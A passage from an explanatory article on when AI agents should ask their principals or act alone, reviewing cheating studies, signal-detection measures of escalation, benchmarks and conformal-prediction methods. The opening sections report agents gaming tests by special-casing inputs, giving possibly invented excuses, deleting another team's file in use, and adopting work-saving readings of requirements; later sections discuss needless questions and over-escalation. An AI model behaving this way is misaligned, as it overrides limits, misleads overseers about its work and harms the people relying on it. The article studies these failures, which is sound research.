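The exact order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. These rates can't be compared directly with those from ImpossibleBench, whose tasks had no honest solution. The best current agents rarely cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios, while some other recent agents cheat more than half the time.

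Gray Swan counts crossing a forbidden boundary as cheating, as well as fooling a scoring system. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This was an honest mistake if nothing showed the agent that the file was in use, but it was cheating if the agent saw that it was and deleted it anyway to reach its target. The other team loses the file either way, but the remedies differ because a clearer instruction or an answered question would have prevented the honest mistake, whereas the cheating agent already had the information it needed.

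A program that returns 3 for the one input in the faulty test, and correct answers for everything else, can hardly come from misunderstanding the task. Other cases are harder to judge. One ImpossibleBench task was to make Django, a web framework, use new names for two database settings, but the altered test required the value under an old name. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and said it was preserving backward compatibility. An AI monitor accepted this explanation, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model had made up an excuse or had misunderstood.

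Asking the agent doesn't reliably settle it either. AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, without assuming an intent to deceive. When it asked models about their shortcuts, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

### Readings that save the agent work

An agent can also recognize what an instruction requires, consider a choice that meets the requirement, and then commit to one that doesn't for a reason it finds acceptable. Wang and Zhang (2026) study this behavior in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*. They distinguish it from reward hacking, in which a system exploits something it can observe, such as a test result. In the cases they study, the agent can't observe whether its choice is correct.

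In one example, the agent had to write a function that repairs failed fields in a data record "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that were already correct. It first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields, but then decided to merge everything, which could overwrite correct fields. It wrote that this was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished program failed two of 69 tests.

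Wang and Zhang sort the reasons agents give for departing from a requirement into four types. Before any coding, they asked two models which requirements the models had concluded could be handled differently from how the task stated them. The table shows how often each reason came up in 113 tasks, with an example of how an agent might avoid the three-hour backup test.

| Reason | Example | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
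|---|---|---|---|
| The words can mean something else | "Tested" can mean that the files are there. | 36 | 77 |
| Some cases won't arise | Nobody will need the archived accounts, so they can be left out. | 22 | 95 |
| A weaker version is good enough | One file in ten will do. | 19 | 32 |
| Another requirement conflicts | A full test would delay the migration. | 13 | 23 |

These figures show how often the agents were inclined to depart from a requirement, but not how often they broke it. Some reports concerned choices the agent hadn't settled, and Wang and Zhang didn't check every report against the finished code. Not every departure saved work. The agent with the data record wanted to keep an error message that the task didn't require, although it also called its choice the "simplest implementation".

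Ordinary self-review tends to miss these departures because the agent still accepts the reasoning behind them. Wang and Zhang's remedy, SATISFIX, has the agent report its departures as if advising the task's writers on how to revise it. It then tells the agent that the task hasn't changed and has it reconsider each choice. Over four runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, this raised the share of tasks solved from 44.3% to 50.2%, compared with 46.2% for a common self-review method.

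Most of the improvement seems to have come from the report. In single runs, the agent solved 49 of the 113 tasks without help, 50 after an ordinary check for mistakes, 54 after making the report, and 56 after the full procedure. Differences of a few tasks could be due to chance. The agent was also falsely told that the request for the report came from the task's maintainers, which the next message corrected. A real principal could honestly ask, "Where have you departed from what I wrote, and why?"

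An agent should be less sure of its reasons for reading an assignment a certain way when that reading saves it work. The easier reading is still often right, and an agent that always chose the harder one would do a lot of unwanted work, such as spending three hours on what the principal meant as a quick check. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that looking at the file list counts as a test, but its work-saving readings turn out to be right only 70% of the time. If it needs 75% confidence to act without asking, it should ask, because its record falls below that threshold even though its own estimate is above it.

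### Which evidence is enough

An agent should hold back the affected step and ask its principal when an action is outside its scope or the task can't be done as stated. Either reason is enough by itself. More confidence about what the principal wants wouldn't help, because the agent would still lack the authority or the means to do it.

An agent should return to its principal when its instructions have competing readings and it has no good reason to prefer one, or when its preference is too weak to justify the risk. Otherwise it should act on the reading it prefers and report which one it chose. Similarly, under the law, an agent should ask about an obvious ambiguity if it can reach the principal in time.

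An agent needs stronger evidence to act on its own reading of an assignment when the action could do permanent harm or the reading would save it work, but neither condition shows that the reading is wrong. If the assignment contains a slip with only one plausible correction, or the agent finds a fact the principal may not know, it should normally proceed and tell the principal, provided that he can still reverse what it does.

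The answers can change when these conditions combine. If there are two sets of backups and deletion is permanent, the agent must be much surer which set to delete before it acts. If last night's backup failed and the old set can't be recovered once deleted, the agent should tell the principal and wait for his reply, even though his instruction is clear. If he confirms the instruction, the agent should delete the files.

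Two weak signals can add up, as in the backup test. An agent that only looks at the file list and then permanently deletes the old backups could leave the company with no working copy. It should run the full test or ask whether the principal will accept less. An impossible task is also more dangerous if the agent can reach things outside its scope. The agent that is 300 GB short and has found an administrator's password has two separate reasons to stop, but the password also gives it an easy way to finish the task.

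### Can the agent reinterpret the list?

An agent that can reason its way around a requirement can do the same with this list. It might decide that a deletion isn't permanent because somebody may have a copy, or that a password is within its scope because it was allowed to read the script. More detailed wording can reduce this problem but not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that explicit prohibitions and penalties cut cheating on a security benchmark from 33.0% to 8.5%.

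Some items on the list leave less to the agent's judgement than others, though the objection is right that no wording can close every gap. The harness can detect a permission error, a command that bypasses the recycle bin, or two plans that would delete different files, and can then pause the action whatever the agent thinks. It is harder for the harness to detect that the principal doesn't know something, or that the agent has chosen a reading because it is convenient.

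When an agent decides not to ask, it can at least write down why, as European courts must when they decline to refer a question. A principal can reject a reason like "I didn't run the full test because the file list looked complete" in seconds, if he sees it before the old backups are gone. AISI's results suggest that such explanations will sometimes be missing or wrong, so he also needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit.

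## How can the threshold for asking be measured?

How often an agent asks is a poor measure of whether it asks at the right times. An agent that asks in half its tasks may have picked out the doubtful half, or it may be asking at random. Counting correct decisions is better, but two agents can get the same score when one asks too often and the other too rarely. Researchers therefore have to measure two things separately: how well an agent distinguishes cases that need a question from those that don't, and how readily it asks.

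### Sensitivity and readiness to ask

Signal detection theory provides a way to measure an agent's threshold for asking. Suppose each instruction gives the agent some amount of evidence that it should ask. Instructions that need a question usually give more, but some clear instructions look doubtful and some faulty ones look fine, so the amounts of evidence from the two kinds form overlapping bell curves. The agent asks whenever the evidence passes a cut-off, called its criterion.

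*Beyond detection rate* lists the four possible outcomes under their usual names. When a question is needed, asking is a hit and failing to ask is a miss, or missed escalation. When no question is needed, asking is a false alarm, or needless escalation, and going ahead is a correct rejection.

If *H* is the share of hits among cases that need a question, and *F* is the share of false alarms among the others, then

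*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for an agent that can't tell the cases apart. Bias, *c*, is 0 for an agent that leans neither way and positive for one that needs a lot of evidence before it asks. It runs in the opposite direction to the confidence threshold, so an agent that asks unless it is nearly certain has a high threshold and a low *c*.

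Suppose two agents each face 100 instructions that need a question and 100 that don't.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when a question was needed | 80 | 60 |
| Asked when it wasn't | 30 | 10 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.37 | 1.54 |
| Bias, *c* | −0.16 | 0.51 |

For agent A, *z*(0.80) is 0.842 and *z*(0.30) is −0.524, so *d′* is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366 and *c* is −½(0.842 − 0.524) = −0.159.

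Both agents are right 75% of the time, but B is slightly better at recognising when a question is needed and much more reluctant to ask. If B lowered its criterion for asking until it asked 30 needless questions, as A does, it would catch about 84 of the 100 cases that need one. B's developer could therefore improve it just by making it ask more readily. A already asks readily, so its developer would have to make it better at recognising gaps.

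Which agent is more useful today depends on how much worse a mistake is than a question and on how often instructions are faulty. In these 200 cases, A asks 40 more questions than B and makes 20 fewer mistakes, so A is better if one mistake is worse than two questions. If only one instruction in 20 needs a question, A asks 325 times in 1,000 instructions and B asks 125 times, but A makes only 10 fewer mistakes. A is then better only if one mistake is worse than 20 questions.

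A test of this size can establish the difference in bias but not the difference in sensitivity. The gap in *d′* is 0.17, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.56. Confirming a gap that small would take over a thousand cases of each kind, unless both agents faced the same cases and tended to find the same ones hard.

### Doctors and language models

Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to refer a patient to a specialist. In *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018) gave 216 English family doctors 44 short descriptions of patients who might have lung cancer. The researchers calculated that half the patients had a high enough risk to need urgent referral under national guidelines. The doctors urgently referred 46.4% of those patients and 22.8% of the others. Their average *d′*, a measure of how well they distinguished the two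 groups, was only 0.77, and individual scores ranged from −0.28 to 1.91.

Kostopoulou and colleagues found that doctors at clinics where a large share of urgent referrals turned out to have cancer were less inclined to refer, but no better at telling which patients had it. Earlier researchers had treated a large share as partly a sign of good practice. Similarly, an agent whose questions nearly always prove necessary may be reluctant to ask rather than good at judging when to ask.

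Liu and colleagues use their paired tasks to apply the same method to 17 AI models. They count refusals along with questions, so their *c* measures readiness to hold back, whether by asking or by refusing. Sensitivity ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73) but very different values of *c* (0.47 and 0.01), so GPT-5.5 was much more inclined to act. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, sensitivity hardly changed while *c* rose from 0.49 to 0.76. A developer who saw only that the newer model held back less often when it should might have wrongly concluded that its judgement had got worse.

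If bias (*c*) and sensitivity (*d′*) are separate, telling a model to be more careful should change its bias more than its sensitivity. When Liu and colleagues added a strict policy on when to refuse or ask, Opus 4.7's *c* fell from 0.01 to −0.65, while its *d′* stayed almost the same. The model then held back on 40.7% of the tasks it should have done, up from 18.8%. With Gemini 3 Flash, the same policy also raised *d′*, from 1.49 to 1.90, perhaps because it specified what kinds of problem to look for.

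The separation also held approximately when models judged whether texts were written by AI. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that telling models that 80% rather than 20% of the texts were AI-written moved *c* by an average of 1.19 and *d′* by 0.14. It concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt.

Doctors seem to be more consistent. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* (Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues, 2025) describes 165 doctors who took part in two earlier studies of different cancers, about a year apart. Those more inclined to refer patients in one study tended to be more inclined in the other, although their sensitivity in the two studies was uncorrelated.

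A model's bias may not carry over from one test to another. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 44 open models on whether to use a tool in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. Among the 18 models they could compare, readiness to act on these questions was almost unrelated to readiness to act on three of four other benchmarks. They also warn that a *c* calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on each benchmark's mix of examples. It can be used to rank models on the same benchmark, but a *c* of 0.5 may mean different things on different benchmarks.

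### Reading a threshold from behaviour

In "Act or Escalate?", published in April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju directly estimate how sure an agent has to be before it acts, which *c* doesn't show. They do this by telling each model how reliable its predictions are likely to be.

One study used records of real human decisions. Models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate more highly. Each case came with a signal about accuracy, such as the fact that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had been approved. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the decision to a person.

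The researchers tested eight models from four families, with 250 cases in each condition. All eight escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to its escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. They call this accuracy the model's implicit threshold.

The table also shows how much worse a mistake would have to be than asking to justify each threshold. For example, a model with a threshold of 75% behaves as if a mistake is four times as bad as asking. Nobody had told the models in these runs how bad either would be.

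| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of a mistake, in questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

Model size did not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Stronger models are available in late 2026, so these figures are more useful for showing how widely models can differ than for choosing one.

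A threshold above 100% suggests that Llama 3.3 70B usually escalated, regardless of the signal. Taken literally, it means the model would hand over most decisions even if its predictions were certain to be right, since the fitted line was still above 50% when accuracy reached 100%. That reading is less safe because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the researchers could find the crossing point only by extending the line.

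Even a threshold inside the range can mislead, because it doesn't show how steeply the escalation rate falls as accuracy rises. Suppose a model escalates 60% of cases when its accuracy is 50%, and 40% when its accuracy is 100%. A straight line through those points crosses 50% escalation at 75% accuracy, which looks ideal if a mistake is four times as bad as a question. Yet the model's choice to escalate is almost random at every level of accuracy. Evaluations should therefore report a measure of sensitivity alongside the threshold.

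### Overconfidence and ways to correct it

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also ran the cases without the accuracy signal. If a model then escalated as often as it had when told it was 90% accurate, they inferred that 90% was the model's own estimate of its accuracy. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The inference assumes that removing the signal changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy and not, for example, how suspicious it is of the task.

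The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but that average concealed large errors. The model underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. Overconfidence also did not predict a low threshold. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but still escalated most of the time.

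The researchers then told two models that a wrong action would be four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the best threshold for acting. They also let the models reason longer before answering. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
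| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen the costs hardly helped unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. GPT-5-mini improved with either stated costs or reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest reasoning setting still allows some reasoning.

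Fine-tuning worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the signal and calculated the expected loss from acting. If the signal gives an accuracy of 80% and a mistake is as bad as asking four questions, the expected loss from acting is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 questions, which is less than asking one question, so the model should act. After training, it chose correctly in nearly every case, including all the cases about film, a subject it had not trained on.

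When the researchers removed the signal, the trained model was right only about 84% of the time. At a cost ratio of four, that fell to between 48% and 68%, depending on the test. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. The training had taught it to apply a threshold to a number it was given, but not to estimate how likely it was to be wrong.

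### Predicting an answer and interpreting an assignment

"Act or Escalate?" doesn't test whether a model notices that a decision is needed, because every case ends by asking it whether to act or escalate. In the hotel booking cases, the model also knows both possible outcomes. A model could have a perfect threshold on this test and still delete the first set of old backups it finds without checking for a second.

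In the test, the model also escalates by writing a single digit, and escalating always settles the matter. A real agent has to write a question that its principal can understand, and the answer may be incomplete. All mistakes in the test are equally bad, and the model must either act or ask, with no option to take a reversible step such as moving the files. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that real escalation involves more complicated choices and uncertain consequences.

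The test is still a useful check on the last step, because a model that acts too readily when it is told the odds will probably not do better when it has to estimate them. But passing shows only that the model can weigh uncertainty it has been told about.

### What would the questions have recovered?

In AM-Bench, nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that asked and waited was usually scored as having failed. Huang and colleagues estimate what would have happened if someone had answered, without using real or simulated people.

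They replace the result of every run that contained a question with results from the same model, harness and task under complete instructions. Their formula is

estimated success = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*.

*C* is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't. *J* is 1 if it finished the task within the limits. *F* is the share of the three matching runs with complete instructions that succeeded. If the agent asked and two of those three runs succeeded, its score becomes two thirds. If the agent didn't ask, it keeps its original score.

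A failure is recoverable if complete instructions would have been expected to prevent it. The last column below shows how many of the recoverable failures occurred in runs where the agent asked something.

| What the instruction lacked | Observed success | Estimated success | Recoverable failures reached by a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.7% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% | 37.0% |
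| Constraint ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% | 7.0% |
| Constraint missing | 0.0% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

Answers to the agents' questions would have nearly tripled success when the goal was missing. They would have made little difference when a constraint was missing, because agents rarely asked in those runs. Knowing the constraint could still have helped, since about 65% of the constraint-missing runs in which agents did ask would have succeeded with complete instructions.

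The estimate assumes that any question brings back all the missing information, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. An agent that asked only about a file format is scored as if it had also learned that some data was off limits. The method also ignores anything the agent did before it asked, so if the agent opened a protected profile and then asked a question, its estimated score treats the profile as unopened. Both assumptions probably make the gains for constraints look larger than they would be. The estimate also leaves out the time the principal spends answering.

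The correction can still change which system looks best. Across the incomplete tasks, agents using the NullClaw harness had a success rate of 19.9%, compared with 22.2% for those using Codex. But the NullClaw agents asked far more questions, and with the estimated answers their rate was 36.0%, compared with 29.6% for the Codex agents. A benchmark that leaves questions unanswered and reports only finished work will favour agents that guess.

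### Limits of these measures

Sensitivity and bias both depend on someone's decision about which cases needed a question. Liu and colleagues used software to generate their tasks, and three annotators each judged between 94% and 98% of a sample to be well designed. A language model then classified whether each agent had held back, and it agreed with the majority of annotators on 196 of 200 responses. But when either of two other models, or a vote of all three, replaced that judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for getting both versions of a task right varied between 55.1% and 64.2%, enough to change which model ranks first.

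Even perfect agreement about what the agent did wouldn't show that its principal wanted to be asked. The studies of doctors have a similar problem because, as *Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* explains, they took the correct answer from a national guideline rather than from whether the patient had cancer. A guideline is a reasonable standard for doctors because it sets out when they should all refer patients, but no guideline covers whether a particular person would rather answer a question about old backups or risk losing one set.

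The value of asking also depends on who answers. In Tang and colleagues' study, a simulated principal gave much fuller answers than people did, and AM-Bench's estimate in effect assumes an even better respondent. A developer who sets the threshold using simulated users will therefore probably make the agent ask too often.

Results depend on the harness as well as the model. When Liu and colleagues moved Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's own harness to OpenClaw, the share of relevant tasks in which it correctly held back rose from 79.0% to 92.2%, but its success rate on tasks it should have done fell from 76.1% to 69.5%. GPT-5.5's results hardly changed when it moved to OpenClaw. The provider used to access Opus also changed, which may explain part of the difference in its results.

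The wording of a test can bias its results. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions so that "No" meant the model should act. For four of the 16 models tested this way, most of the apparent reluctance to act was actually a preference for answering "No".

A model that recognises a test may also behave more carefully than it would at work, and an explicit choice between acting and escalating makes the purpose of a test easy to guess. Researchers can reduce this risk by placing test cases among ordinary tasks and comparing the results with records of normal use, but they can't rule it out, because a model may detect details they overlooked.

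Finally, the same agent may ask in one run and not in another. Liu and colleagues ran their tasks three times with two models. GPT-5.5's result varied between runs in 16.2% of the cases where the agent should have held back, and Kimi K2.5's in 37.3%. Their overall scores were much steadier, so a single run can give a fair average, but it is poor evidence of how an agent will handle a particular instruction.

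### A protocol based on the principal's judgement

A better test would use people who already delegate this kind of work and draw its cases from their past assignments, so that each person knows what they meant. It would separately vary the ambiguity of the instruction, the harm from a mistake, and the burden of asking. In daily work these may change together, for instance if people phrase dangerous requests more carefully, which would make it impossible to tell which one the agent responded to.

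For the backups, the researchers could create four levels of ambiguity. The disk holds one set of backups, or it holds two and earlier messages point to one of them strongly, weakly or not at all. A wrong deletion wastes either 40 minutes, if the server keeps deleted files, or 500, if it doesn't. The agent should be able to find out whether the server keeps them by checking its settings, since Ji and colleagues found that just mentioning a live system in the instruction had little effect. A question takes the principal either 2 minutes, if he can answer from memory, or 20, if he has to look through old records. Combining these gives 16 versions of the task.

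The threshold formula predicts how confident the agent should be before it deletes anything without asking:

| | A question costs 2 minutes | A question costs 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs 40 minutes | 95% | 50% |
| A mistake costs 500 minutes | 99.6% | 96% |

An agent with a fixed threshold of 90% would ask too often in one of these situations and too rarely in the other three. Measuring a threshold as high as 99.6% would take too many cases to be practical, but researchers could check whether the agent asks more when mistakes are worse and less when questions are harder to answer.

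The agent would work in a copy of the principal's system, with its usual harness and permissions, and its prompt wouldn't mention escalation. If it asked a question, the principal would answer in his own words. The researchers would also save the system's state when the agent asked and have a second copy of the agent continue from there on its best guess, to see whether the question had prevented a mistake.

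Later, the principal would see the information the agent had when it chose, along with the costs, and say whether he would have wanted a question. He shouldn't learn what the agent did until he has answered, because a lucky guess can make a question look unnecessary in hindsight. Comparing his answers with the agent's choices would give the hits and false alarms needed to calculate *d′* and *c*. Commanders in Shattuck's exercise similarly judged their subordinates' decisions, but here the principal also judges whether the agent should have asked first.

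Principals should judge some of the same cases again a few weeks later to show how consistent each of them is. If they reverse themselves on one case in six, an agent can't be expected to match them much more closely than that. Researchers should calculate results for each principal as well as for the group. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that doctors' willingness to refer depended partly on how much they valued the benefits to patients and how serious they thought it was to miss a cancer. Principals probably differ in similar ways, so an agent set to the average could annoy one person with questions and take risks that another wouldn't accept.

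With 30 principals judging each version once, the test would need 480 judgements. That should be enough to detect a large change in how readily an agent asks, but not a small difference in sensitivity. The test would also miss limits that nobody could have seen, such as a lawsuit that requires the company to keep the old backups. A principal who judges only by what the agent could see would say that no question was needed, so the researchers should separately record any harm that would have followed.

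## What makes AI agents ask at the right moment?

A developer whose agent asks at the wrong times can retrain the model or change the software around it. Training requires a way to score each question, and the obvious scores are misleading. If the developer rewards every question that comes before a success, the agent gets credit for questions it didn't need to ask. Rewarding questions that reveal a lot about the user may teach the agent to ask about things that don't affect the task.

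### Putting a value on a question

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, score a question by comparing what happens with and without it. Their method, released in October, defines the value of asking about a detail *z* after a conversation *h* as

value(*h*, *z*) = *Q*(*h*, *z*) − *V*(*h*).

*Q* is the agent's average score if it first asks about *z*, and *V* is its average if it chooses its own actions, which may include asking something else. As with the value of information, a question has no value if its answer wouldn't change what the agent does.

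The value of asking also depends on what the agent does with the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied the phrase into a malformed search, so it gained nothing from asking.

Training repeats five steps:

1. At some point in a simulated conversation, the software lists up to six details that may be missing.
2. It picks two of them. A small predictor, called the controller, favours details it expects to be worth asking about. The second pick ignores the controller's predictions, so that training can reveal questions it has undervalued.
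3. From that same point, with the same hidden wishes for the simulated user, the agent plays out the task five times. In two runs it carries on as it likes, in two it first asks about the first detail, and in one it first asks about the second.
4. The differences in average score train the controller. If the runs without a set question score 0.4 and 0.6, and the runs that ask about the first detail score 0.7 and 0.9, that question is worth 0.3. The same scores train the agent to repeat whatever did better than carrying on.
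5. The updated agent and controller begin the next round.

The values need constant updating because they change as the agent learns. Asking helps the agent more as it gets better at using answers, and less as it gets better at working alone. When the researchers stopped updating the controller during training, average scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

After training, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero. The rule works well only if it gives the right weight to the user's time. When a benchmark sets no penalty for asking, the method applies none, so even a tiny expected benefit triggers a question.

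### Asking often and asking rightly

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One test was IN3, a collection of vague and clear requests. The trained agent asked a question for 85.6% of the vague requests. Across all requests, it correctly chose between asking and proceeding 83.95% of the time, compared with 65.74% before training and 77.47% for the best rival method.

An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure. Since the overall figure is lower than 85.6%, the tested agent must have done worse on clear requests than on vague ones, and it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the clear ones. That share would be about 18% if half the requests were clear, and about 31% if only one in ten was.

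Agents also find it easier to notice that information is missing than to obtain it. On IN3, the agent recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On AskMind, a test whose questions have necessary information removed, it obtained everything it needed in 34.9% of tasks but answered 48.4% correctly. It therefore answered at least 13.5% of tasks correctly without all the information it needed.

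All of these users were simulated. The training method also requires replaying one conversation several times with the same user, which would be hard to do with real people.

### What a question recovers

Testing whether an agent asks when it should requires tasks in which a question is necessary. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) creates such tasks by removing information from long, fully specified ones. The tasks come from three benchmarks covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools.

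A language model first marks the phrases that state a goal, a constraint, an input such as a file, or background. It estimates how badly the task would suffer without each phrase and how easily an agent could guess it, then deletes one or two of the most important. It can also replace a phrase with something vague, such as "the file". Vague phrases can be harder for agents than deletions, because agents tend to guess confidently at what they mean.

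Agents then attempt the shortened task several times. If every attempt fails, the missing detail was critical. Agents that succeed every time could work the detail out and didn't need to ask. The researchers discard cases where the deletion leaves a different but complete task, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". The final set contains 285 incomplete tasks.

They also gave agents a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, who knew the original task and gave information only about the missing parts. The table shows results for four models on the online tools benchmark. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded, and the last column divides the improvement by the number of questions the model asked over the whole benchmark.

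| Model | Complete tasks | Incomplete tasks | Incomplete tasks, with the tool | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. Its readiness to ask helped on software repairs, where it asked in 81% of runs and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of those runs, and its score stayed at 79%. On office tasks, no model gained more than about seven points.

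An agent can score well on gain per question by asking very little. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ratio of all, 0.24, on the office tasks, where it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points. A principal would also want to know how many failures remained.

### Telling the agent that the user is busy

Pu and colleagues also tested Sonnet 4.5 on the online tools benchmark with four descriptions of the user, each giving different information about the user's time. They measured progress through each task. Without the asking tool, Sonnet scored 39.3%.

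| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Sonnet sensibly asked fewer questions when the user was described as busy, and also when the missing detail was easy to guess. It averaged about one question per run when the gap was critical and the user was waiting, compared with 0.22 when the gap was harmless and the user was busy.

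The later questions helped much less than the earlier ones. Going from 124 questions to 186 gained 6.6 points, while the next 80 gained only 2.3. The experiment didn't measure how much 62 more interruptions would have burdened the busy user, so we can't tell whether he was right to give up those 6.6 points.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that, under certain assumptions, uses past cases to set a threshold that keeps an agent's failure rate below a chosen level. Describing a user as very busy gives the developer no such limit. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to robots that plan with a language model, in a system called KnowNo. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal.

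KnowNo works like this:

1. The language model lists four possible actions, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each a probability.
2. Before the robot goes into use, people mark the right option in *N* sample situations. Each situation gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option, so a high score means that the model doubted the right answer.
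3. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate *ε* and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The cut-off *q* is the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose a developer has 99 past instructions about backups and accepts a 10% failure rate. The cut-off is then the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.70, the agent keeps any reading it considers at least 30% likely. An agent that gives 62% to last year's set, 33% to the recent set and 5% to both would ask which of the first two the principal meant. If it instead gave them 85%, 10% and 5%, it would delete last year's set without asking.

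The guarantee depends on how the new case's score ranks among the 99 old ones. If all 100 cases come from the same source, the new score is equally likely to fall in any place in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cut-off, which keeps the right reading among the options. If the principal then always chooses correctly, the agent acts correctly at least 90% of the time.

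This works even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A worse model leaves more options on the list and asks more often. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-2L both met a target of 85%, but GPT-3.5 asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks and PaLM-2L in 67%.

With PaLM-2L, the kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. With a simpler rule based on the same probabilities, it had to ask in 81% of tasks to do as well. But the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action, not whether the arm carries it out.

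For jobs with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each sample by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so that the guarantee covers the whole sequence. On a toy-sorting job with a 75% success target, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials, so often that a principal might reasonably prefer to do the job himself.

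### Where the guarantee stops

The new cases must resemble the ones used for calibration. If a developer calibrates an agent on routine clean-ups and the company then begins a server migration, the 90% guarantee no longer holds. The agent must also stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing a model's numerical precision or the randomness of its output can break the guarantee, even if the tasks are the same. A provider could make such a change to save money without the principal knowing.

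The guarantee is also an average, so an agent could get many permanent deletions wrong and still meet a 10% target if it got every file name right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends calibrating separately for decisions whose failures differ in severity. This is difficult for rare decisions because the formula in step 3 requires at least 99 labelled cases for a 1% failure rate, and few principals have 99 past deletions to label.

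With this method, the developer decides how many mistakes are acceptable, and that determines how many questions the agent asks. The threshold formula instead weighs one downside against another. The method's guarantee about results also depends on the person answering correctly, which real principals often fail to do.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the number of questions or find other uses for the method. *Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model write out its reasoning before calibration, and *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the method to teams of robots. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) penalize the model during training whenever a wrong option stays on the list with the right one. They report that the model asks for help less often than models trained in other ways.

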